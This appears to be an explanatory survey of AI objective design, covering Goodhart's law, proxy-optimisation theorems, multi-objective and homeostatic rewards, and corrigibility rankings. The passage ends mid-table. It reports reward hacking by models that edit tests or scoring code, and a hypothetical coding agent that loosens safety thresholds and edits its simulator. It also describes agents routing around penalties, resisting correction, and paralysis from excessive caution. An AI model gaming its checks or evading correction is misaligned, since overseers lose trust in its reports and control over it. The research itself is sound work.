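# AI objectives with built-in uncertainty, complexity or competing goals

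## What makes a goal too easy to optimise, and why is that dangerous?

An AI system's objective is whatever its developers build or train it to score highly on. A chess program's objective is to win, and a video site's ranking system may aim to maximise watch time. People rarely manage to write down, or teach by example, everything they want from such a system. A system that pursues a slightly wrong objective with great skill can produce an extreme outcome that nobody wanted. Some AI safety proposals try to prevent this by changing the objective so that no single extreme outcome scores best.

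Objectives come in two main forms. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward is a number the training process returns after the system acts, and training adjusts the system towards behaviour that received higher rewards. An optimiser is any process that searches for whatever scores highest, such as a training algorithm, a planning program or a government department with a target to meet. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser prefers it to a certain 4 but not to a certain 6.

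The objective a system receives is usually a proxy for what its designers want, because the real goal is often too complicated to measure or write down. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of schools that care about education but measure test scores, and people who care about their health but count steps. Rationality alone does not supply a better goal. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms (for instance, if it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c) acts as if it were maximising some utility function. Neth points out that the axioms do not restrict which function that is, so a perfectly coherent agent could still kill everyone.

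### Three routes to a simple optimum

A proxy is too easy to optimise when it has a simple optimum, meaning a best-scoring outcome that is extreme and easy to find. In the simplest case, the score keeps rising with the amount of one thing, so the best outcome is as much of that thing as resources allow. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a machine that maximises only happiness. A weak version might give people a little more freedom, because freedom makes them slightly happier. A version with the same objective but a more powerful search has better options, and its best outcome is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

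A goal can also have a simple optimum because its score leaves things out. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. This improves its research at first, but later the staff flood journals with variations of one paper, because significance and originality do not count towards the total.

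Finally, the easiest way to get a high score may be to interfere with the scoring. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) mentions a program that returned an empty list, which passed as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the target output. Recent models do this in more sophisticated ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. More than a year later, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still found that agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding solutions to the automated tests that check their work.

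Most recorded cases have done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a harmful one, in which a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to the agent's competence, because an agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

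### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimises the proxy strongly. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) set them out more formally. The table's four examples, all about height and basketball, come from Garrabrant's post.

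| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy | The best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse |
| Extremal | At extreme values of the proxy, the world no longer resembles the one in which proxy and goal went together | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
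| Causal | Proxy and goal are correlated, but forcing the proxy up leaves the goal where it was | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Regressional error arises with every inexact proxy, and Garrabrant considers it the most benign of the four. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, though it will probably do less well than its score suggests. Simple optima mostly fall under the extremal variant, which Garrabrant illustrates with points scattered in a ball, where proxy and goal are correlated. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy score, it will probably do well on the goal too. With enough draws, however, the highest-scoring point lies at the very edge of the ball, where the proxy is at its maximum and the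 goal is close to zero, because the boundary of what is possible now determines the result instead of the correlation.

The measured goal diverges further from the real one when large errors in the measure are more common relative to large amounts of real value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it lowers the expected value of the real goal. A system comes closer to the strong regime as the error's tail gets heavier, meaning that extreme errors become more likely.

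### When leaving things out must cause harm

Goodhart's law describes a tendency but gives no conditions under which harm must follow. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) found such conditions for proxies that omit some of what a person values. Their model describes the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute the person values. The person's true utility U and a cost function C both increase with every attribute. Because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot moves the world through possible states until it can't increase the proxy any further.

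If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the optimum.

Unbounded loss requires two further conditions:

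- For any level of utility u, the states that are affordable and worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either unaffordable or worse than u.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

When both hold, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy pushes true utility down to u or below, however low u is. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee this general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource cost, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Compactness follows from ordinary economic assumptions, namely that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number. Falling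 sensitivity includes diminishing returns, where each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. The robot keeps moving resources from goods whose loss people feel more and more to goods they already have in plenty.

In a simple example, four goods share a budget of 100, and true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. An equal split of 25 each gives the highest possible true value, 4 × √25 = 20. If the proxy is the sum of the square roots of only the first two goods, its optimum is 50, 50, 0, 0, where true value is 2 × √50, or about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration has the same arithmetic. A content recommender can serve ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, under a limit of 100 on the sum of their squares, but its designers include only the first two in the proxy. True utility rises for a while, levels off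 and then falls quickly.

The size of the loss depends on how value changes as the amount of a good approaches zero. The table shows the true value as the robot reduces the two unmentioned goods, calculated first with square roots and then with natural logarithms.

| Amount left of each unmentioned good | Amount of each good in the proxy | True value, square roots | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
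| 25 | 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 49 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 49.99 | 14.3 | −1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 49.9999 | 14.2 | −10.6 |

With square roots, the damage cannot exceed 14.1. With logarithms, it has no limit, and each further hundredfold cut in the two neglected goods adds another 9.2. This is the theorem's case of unbounded loss, because attributes defined as the logarithms of the amounts have no minimum, and the feasible states above any given value still form a closed and bounded set.

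Neth thinks that unbounded loss is the wrong thing to look for. Compactness fails for every utility function that has a lower limit, yet proxies do harm even with such a limit. A minimum can also let the robot improve on the starting point. If the four goods start at 9 each, with most of the budget unspent, true value under square roots is 12, and the robot's extreme split raises it to 14.1. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. In the example, the highest true value possible with one good at zero is 3 × √33.3, about 17.3, so from any starting point worth more than that, the robot is certain to make things worse in the end. This claim is weaker than unbounded loss but more useful, since it needs only a ranking of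 outcomes and fits a world that already works tolerably well.

### Two remedies, and a gap they leave

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. A suitably built proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

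The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could gain slightly on the proxy while destroying a great deal elsewhere before the next update. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the proxy. Optimising a proxy made of the currently most sensitive attributes then raises true utility near the present state. The person can repeat such steps as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not obstruct the updates.

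Together the remedies reach the best possible state. At each step the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. Suppose there are 64, 16, 16 and 4 units of four goods, and true value is the sum of the square roots, which is 18. The first step evens out the largest and smallest amounts at 34 each, raising true value to 19.7. Two more steps bring all four goods to 25 and true value to 20. Neth objects that this procedure requires someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. A cruder rule, to stop when things get worse, requires less, but someone must still notice the decline in time and know that the optimisation caused it.

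Including every attribute in the proxy would not be enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value and err only in how they trade one thing against another. Their example is a restaurant agent whose proxy rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some such proxies, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that for any state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to that state or arbitrarily close to it. In the example of the four goods, every split that spends the whole budget is such a state, including 100, 0, 0, 0, which is worth 10, less than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored two goods. The theorem does not establish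 how often training would produce such a bad proxy.

### Complex values and complex objectives

Yudkowsky's complexity of value thesis, which underlies these results, holds that an AI which had to do acceptable things without consulting humans further would need a utility function containing a large amount of information, more than any short program could specify. To give an intuition for this, he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. The items do not seem to reduce to one another, and most have no short definition.

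The thesis would follow from three narrower claims: human values consist of many independent facts, they can't be compressed into a simple principle, and they are fragile, meaning that a specification missing a small part may lose nearly all the value. Yudkowsky illustrates fragility with an AI that understands everything about a good life except that someone must be conscious to experience it. He grants that a definite proof would first require settling what makes anything valuable.

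Marklund and colleagues prove a version of the thesis under strong assumptions. They show that a fixed, outcome-based objective must contain at least d/p bits of information about the designer's preferences if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. Here d grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome named in advance. Because p is tiny, the designer has to describe an enormous number of safe outcomes in case most prove unreachable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The weak point is the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by letting values be identical within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays prohibitive.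 Human preferences have much more structure than that, so the figure is better read as a worst case than as an estimate.

The complexity of human values does not imply that an AI's objective should be complex. A neural network with random weights defines a very complicated objective but contains no information about what anyone wants, and Marklund and colleagues use it as an example of what a superintelligent agent should not maximise. The complexity of value thesis also allows objectives that are short to state, provided they point to humans as the source of the values. A comment under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, another copy of Yudkowsky's article, gives examples of these "meta" solutions, such as an AI that learns human values from labelled data and asks about ambiguities.

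Complexity in an objective could therefore help for two reasons. It might carry more information about real human values, or it might change the shape of the objective so that extreme outcomes no longer score best, even though the objective is still wrong in its details. The second is more ambitious because it would provide some safety without a correct specification, and three design ideas aim for it. The first adds more terms to the objective, so that a gain on any one term lowers the score on others. The second gives the system uncertainty over objectives, with a probability for each of several candidates, so that it has reason to avoid outcomes that score terribly under some of them. The third keeps the candidates separate instead of combining them into one score, so the system has no single number to maximise.

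## Does adding competing goals produce a balanced outcome?

An agent with several goals can produce a balanced outcome, but only if the rule that combines the goals favours balance. The number of goals matters much less. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to spend on food (f) and water (w), which each cost 1 per unit. The table shows what it buys under six rules.

| Rule | What the agent maximises | Food | Water | Unspent |
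|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3f + 2w | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns | 3√f + 2√w | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Maximin | the smaller of f and w | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Targets | −3(f − 4)² − 2(w − 3)² | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Strict priority | f, with w only breaking ties | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority up to a threshold | f up to 4, then w | 4 | 6 | 0 |

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert explain why researchers hope that competing goals will help. A machine that pursued only human happiness might keep people in a comfortable cage. If it also had to maximise their autonomy, the cage would lower its score on that goal, so each goal would act as a safety check on the others. Whether the lower score is enough to change the machine's plan depends on the rule for combining the goals.

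### A weighted sum is one objective

The most common rule multiplies each goal by a fixed weight and adds the results. Take objectives u₁, …, uₙ with weights a₁, …, aₙ, and define U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) for every outcome x. U gives each outcome a single number, so it is a utility function. Uncertainty changes nothing, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

E[U] = a₁E[u₁] + … + aₙE[uₙ]

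An agent that maximises the weighted sum therefore makes the same choices as an agent whose only objective is U. The same holds for rewards, which also add up over time, and for weights that are probabilities. Anyone can also split a single objective into as many terms as they like, so counting the terms doesn't help predict how an agent will behave.

In the example, spending the whole budget means w = 10 − f, so the score 3f + 2w becomes 20 + f. Each unit moved from water to food gains 1 point, however little water is left. No pair of weights makes an even split the single best choice. The agent spends the whole budget on whichever good has the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every split scores the same. When the weights are nearly equal, a tiny error in one can move the entire budget from one good to the other, and *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* points out that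 people rarely know the right weights in advance.

The argument also applies beyond sums, because any rule that turns an outcome into one number defines a single objective. This includes the square roots and the maximin rule in the table. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' essay made this point by asking whether multi-objective learning was just ordinary learning with a more complicated objective. The reply was that their agents keep the goals separate while learning and combine them only when choosing an action.

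The order of averaging and applying the maximin rule can matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either 10 food and no water or 10 water and no food. The average is 5 of each, so an agent that applies the rule to the averages rates the toss as highly as a guaranteed 5 of each. An agent that applies the rule to each outcome and then averages rates the toss at zero, because either outcome leaves it without food or without water. The commenter also saw practical benefits in keeping goals separate, since people can inspect the individual values and change the combining rule while the agent is running.

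### Why linear scores peak at corners

The all-food result is an instance of a general fact about linear functions: over a region with flat sides, a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to analyse agents that learn from reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For every policy π they record how often it takes each action a in each state s, counting later steps for less:

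η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. These frequencies together form a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. With finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

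The expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action, so it is linear in η and some corner is always optimal. Adding a second reward function with a fixed weight keeps the total linear, so the maximum stays at the same corner or moves to another. At most, the addition creates a tie, which makes a whole edge or face optimal, including its corners.

A policy at a corner of the policy space need not produce an extreme outcome in the world. If the agent earns 3 points for each unit of food it buys and 2 for each unit of water, the best corner is the policy that always buys food. But a designer could have the state record how much food (f) and water (w) the agent has, and give a final reward of 3√f + 2√w. The best policy is still a corner, but if the agent buys ten whole units, it buys 7 of food and 3 of water. The balance comes from how the reward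 values each state, and adding more rewards that give fixed points per unit would not produce it.

### Diminishing returns and soft maximin

With square roots, the agent shifts spending until the last unit of food and the last unit of water are worth the same. That happens when 3/√f = 2/√w, or f/w = 9/4, so the agent buys 6.9 units of food and 3.1 of water. Small errors in the weights now have small effects, but large errors are still serious. If the designer makes water's weight ten times too large, the agent buys 9.8 units of water and 0.2 of food. Diminishing returns also don't protect a good that the objective omits, as in the earlier example of four goods.

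The maximin rule favours balance most strongly because it counts only the goal doing worst. Its outcome also depends on the units used. If the agent maximises the smaller of 3f and 2w, it buys 4 food and 6 water, so the larger multiplier on food results in less food.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues brought non-linear decision rules into AI safety with *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They argued that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI all involve several conflicting factors, and that an agent should keep a separate utility for each and use a non-linear rule to choose between actions. In their later work on low-impact agents, the agent first raises its safety score to a set threshold and only then maximises performance.

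*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, proposed a smooth alternative for cases where nobody knows the right threshold. The agent passes each objective's value x through a curve and adds the results. In the most successful version, SFELLA, the curve is ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses. A gain of 3 on one objective then becomes 1.4, while a loss of 3 on another becomes −19.1. The two would cancel out in a plain sum, but under SFELLA the gain would have to be almost 200 million to offset the loss. A simpler version, ELA, uses 1 − e⁻ˣ for both gains and losses. Every gain then adds less than 1, so no gain on a single other objective can offset a loss of 0.7, which becomes −1.01.

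Smith and colleagues compared their curves with Vamplew's threshold method in four small grid worlds, each with one reward for performance and one for safety:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles and may drop one on the way, which breaks it.
- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner for good.
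- In Doors, the agent takes a short cut through two doors and should close them behind it.

They ran each world with its original rewards and then with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, to see how much harm a miscalibrated scale would do. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison uses their average score during 5,000 episodes of learning. The table shows the effect of multiplying the performance reward by 100.

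| World | SFELLA, original | SFELLA, ×100 | Threshold, original | Threshold, ×100 | ELA, original | ELA, ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 5.57 | 5.38 | 2.55 | 2.04 | 4.61 | −16.27 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.44 | 27.11 | 26.40 | 27.41 | 18.07 | 1.88 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 | 10.86 | 10.91 | 9.90 | 10.55 | −1.71 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 4.94 | 4.51 | 4.01 | 3.20 | −27.93 |

SFELLA still performed well when the performance reward was inflated, but ELA did badly. Smith and colleagues note that ELA's curve is almost flat for values well above 1, so very good results score barely higher than good ones. Errors in the safety reward caused more trouble. When they shrank that reward a hundredfold in Sokoban, all five methods they tested scored about −15. SFELLA made fewer safety errors than the threshold method in eight of the nine versions of BreakableBottles, but more in every version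 of UnbreakableBottles, where the agent can undo its mistakes.

They suggest that such rules could weaken Goodhart's law, since no single measure would be optimized too hard if none can dominate. The experiments don't test this, because each world had only two goals, both were correct, and the final score was a weighted combination of the same two. A test of Goodhart's law would need a goal that was wrong or missing.

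Strong aversion to losses can lead to what Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. Doing nothing scores zero on every goal, while almost any action hurts at least one goal when there are many. If each plan has a 10% chance of harming each of 20 independent goals, only about 12% of plans harm none, and a strict maximin agent would reject the rest. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent should ask a human when its cautious rule excludes a plan it would have chosen by simply adding the scores and it has no other usable plan.

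### Goals with a target level

Under the rules discussed so far, an extra unit of a good may add nothing, but it never lowers the score. Homeostatic objectives drop that assumption. The name comes from biology, where homeostasis means keeping quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving an AI many objectives of this kind, each with a target level called a setpoint. A simple version penalises the squared distance from each target:

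U(x) = −Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity, sᵢ its setpoint and aᵢ its weight. With targets of 4 food and 3 water, the agent buys exactly those amounts and leaves 3 of its budget unspent, because a fifth unit of food would lower its score. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones, so the agent attends to whichever need is furthest from its target, allowing for the weights. Pihlakas expects such agents to finish a task and then rest, and to resist less when people change the agents' goals.

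The weights matter only when the agent can't reach all its targets together. With a budget of 5, for example, it falls short by 0.8 on food and 1.2 on water. The targets always matter, and a wrong one can bring back the extreme outcome. If someone types 40 instead of 4 as the target for food, the agent spends its whole budget of 10 on food. It still can't get near 40, and because the penalty is squared, each unit spent on food reduces the penalty much more than a unit spent on water would. Pihlakas warns more generally that an unreachable objective would take all the agent's attention because it always stays furthest from being satisfied, and says that the agent would sometimes have to abandon such an objective.

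Mathematically, a homeostatic agent still maximises one function. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes the homeostatic problem as maximising expected utility, where the utility is a power of the distance from the setpoint, with a minus sign. It also describes a separate version that penalises only shortages, so an agent that had eaten too much would not try to become hungrier.

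Researchers who model animal behaviour usually reward each reduction in an agent's distance from its setpoint instead of penalising the distance itself. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the two approaches are equivalent for an agent moving from a starting state to its setpoint. If dₜ is the distance at step t, the rewards dₜ − dₜ₊₁ mostly cancel when summed, leaving the starting distance, which the agent can't change, minus a discounted sum of the later distances. The agent therefore maximises its reward by keeping those later distances small.

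The cancellation also limits the total reward an agent can get this way, which seems to make the reward safe from abuse. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested that idea with a standard learning algorithm in two grid-world puzzles. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned a reward for relieving them. The reward from the needs could never exceed 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs at once.

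An objective can have a balanced, harmless optimum that a standard training method fails to reach. Agents learned the key-and-door puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In the other puzzle, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it. Solving the puzzle was still the best strategy under the objective. On each of 200 sampled layouts, at least one solution scored above 0.75, which is higher than any score possible without solving the puzzle. The best routes Metoyer checked used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal, but the trained agents never learned this and continued to act almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored learning in every run, while with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

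Pihlakas and colleagues have found that language models often drift from targets during long tasks. A commenter on Pihlakas's post worried that a moderate agent might build a successor that maximises without limit.

### Goals in strict order

A designer can rank goals instead of adding them together. Under a lexicographic rule, the agent compares two options on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only if the options tie. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' essay, one commenter calls this the truly multi-objective approach, because the agent never combines the goals into one number.

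Ranking goals produces a balanced outcome only if the agent can fully satisfy the higher goals and move on to the lower ones. If food comes first and more food is always better, the agent spends everything on food, because another crumb is worth more than any amount of water. If food has a threshold of 4, the agent buys 4 food and spends the remaining 6 on water.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a ranking from goals that an agent can satisfy. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The setting is a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. It has five utility functions, in order of priority:

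1. Deference is worth +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches off without waiting.
2. Switch preservation costs the assistant something if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is worth +1 if every statement it makes is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact costs it something if its action changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
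5. Task usefulness is the ordinary objective, which must stay between −B and B.

The ranking is a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with gaps between the weights large enough that lower goals can never outweigh higher ones. For example, with B = 1 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.5, weights of 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions. Acting without approval lowers deference from +1 to −1, which subtracts 22 points. Truthfulness, low impact and the task could add at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, then does the task as well as it can within those limits.

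The argument about weighted sums implies that this assistant has one objective. That seems to conflict with another of Nayebi's results, that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. Those environments contain an action that replaces all future rewards with a very large constant, and catastrophic states that the reward wrongly scores as positive. The positive theorem excludes both problems by assuming that each safety goal is bounded and scores the relevant behaviour correctly. The guarantee therefore comes from the safety goals' bounds and accuracy, and from the gaps between their weights. Keeping five separate functions mainly makes each one easier to learn and check.

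Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors in the learned utilities and the planning. The probability of a safety failure in one round is at most C times the total error, where C grows as the safety margins shrink. With the weights above, C is about 2.5, so if the total error is 0.01, the failure probability is at most about 2.5%.

The theorem for many rounds needs much stronger conditions. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact is smaller than α₄, while M is larger than 4α₄ because the three higher weights all exceed α₄. This condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because M grows with them. Agents that plan ahead typically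 use a much higher discount factor. Metoyer's, for example, used 0.99.

A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a similar concern for a different reason. The reader argued that in an uncertain world, an agent can nearly always slightly raise the probability of satisfying its top goal, so it would never get to the others. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals are tests of the current step and don't depend on predictions about the distant future. The reader accepted that this is true of the formal model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that is so short-sighted about safety and still plans ahead on its task.

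The summary also argues against long lists of goals. In a companion paper, Nayebi proved that, in the worst case, the communication people and AI systems need to agree on a set of objectives grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives. Nayebi offers the four safety goals as a short list that most people could accept. Pihlakas warns that under any strict ranking, pursuing a higher goal may cause an extreme loss on a lower one, so the top of the list has to include everything people could not bear to lose.

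### Penalties and the nearest unblocked strategy

Developers often add a competing goal as a penalty for bad behaviour they have just noticed. Suppose they see the agent buying 10 units of food and no water, so they subtract 100 points from any plan without water. The new best plan is 9.99 units of food and 0.01 of water. If they then penalise any plan with less than 1 unit of water, the agent buys 9 units of food and 1 of water. Each penalty rules out the plans it describes, but the agent still gains from every unit of food, so it moves to the closest plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

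With two goods, the developers would soon find a sensible minimum, but in a world with more options they may never finish adjusting the objective. For example, an AI that maximises human happiness might plan to give people heroin. If its developers penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. If they penalise every known drug, it starts research on a new one. If they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take drugs. For a time it may find nothing better than telling jokes and helping with chores, and the developers conclude that they have fixed the problem. Then it becomes more capable and finds a way to alter people's brains directly, which none of the penalties cover.

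The pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever scores best. It must have so many options that nobody can list all the ones similar to a bad option. And its objective must not fully specify what makes those options bad. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, where anyone can list every square, and the third fails in chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as a win. A similar pattern occurs in tax law, where closing one loophole often leads people to another just outside the new rule.

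A natural reply to such stories, of the kind Paul Christiano gives, is that sensible developers would not build an AI that maximises happiness and then patch it.

He expects that any design with this flaw would also be unworkable for many other reasons, which is a reason to avoid such designs but doesn't solve the problem. Curved scores and targets avoid part of the problem because they change how much the agent gains from each further unit, whereas a penalty only keeps the agent out of one region.

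### Almost maximising can be enough

A complicated objective can be very hard to maximise exactly, but this offers limited protection because an agent can reach an extreme outcome without finding the exact maximum. Suppose shops sell food and water only in packages of many odd sizes. Finding the best combination for a budget of 10 is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. But under the score 3f + 2w, an agent can come very close to the maximum by buying small packages of food until no more fit, which leaves it with almost no water.

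The shape of the score also affects how far a nearly optimal plan can be from balanced. Under 3f + 2w, any plan that achieves at least 99% of the maximum includes at least 9.7 units of food. Under 3√f + 2√w, such a plan includes between about 5.6 and 8.1 units, so a search that falls slightly short of the maximum still produces a reasonable mix.

Karwowski and colleagues show how the same thing happens during training. They describe a learner that always moves through the polytope of policies in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both rise at first. When the learner reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may fall along that face, well before the learner reaches the corner where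 the proxy is highest.

To find out how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, researchers generated many small environments with random true rewards. Each proxy was a weighted sum of the true reward and another random reward, so it usually included the right goal. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Including the right goal therefore did not always prevent the decline, though the decline was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

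The proposed remedy is to stop optimising once the proxy is rising too slowly to guarantee that the true reward is still rising with it. This prevented the decline in every experiment, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper limit on how far the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's. If the real difference exceeds that limit, stopping early may do no better than ordinary optimisation.

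## Can averaging over many possible objectives defeat Goodhart's law?

Designers who don't know which objective is right can list several candidates and give each a probability. The agent then scores every plan by the probability-weighted average of the candidates, known as a mixture. A mixture is still a single objective, so it defeats Goodhart's law only if an agent can optimise it hard without causing harm. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, two AI safety researchers, debated this in online posts from 2018 onwards. Armstrong argued that a mixture could avoid Goodhart's law if it took account of everything the designers know, including how unsure they are. Demski doubted that anyone could build a mixture good enough to withstand strong optimisation.

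### Armstrong's model

Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent that can raise 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero. People certainly care about 5 of them. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100, so each has a 10% chance of mattering. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable sets it to √x. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they need far more investment to reach the same value.

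Armstrong says that stiff variables need 40 times as much investment, but the behaviour he reports fits a factor of 1,600, at which the same investment yields a fortieth of the value. The table uses 1,600, with 40 stiff variables. Its averages follow from his formulas and are about ten times as high as those on his graph.

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown | Expected average of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
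|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

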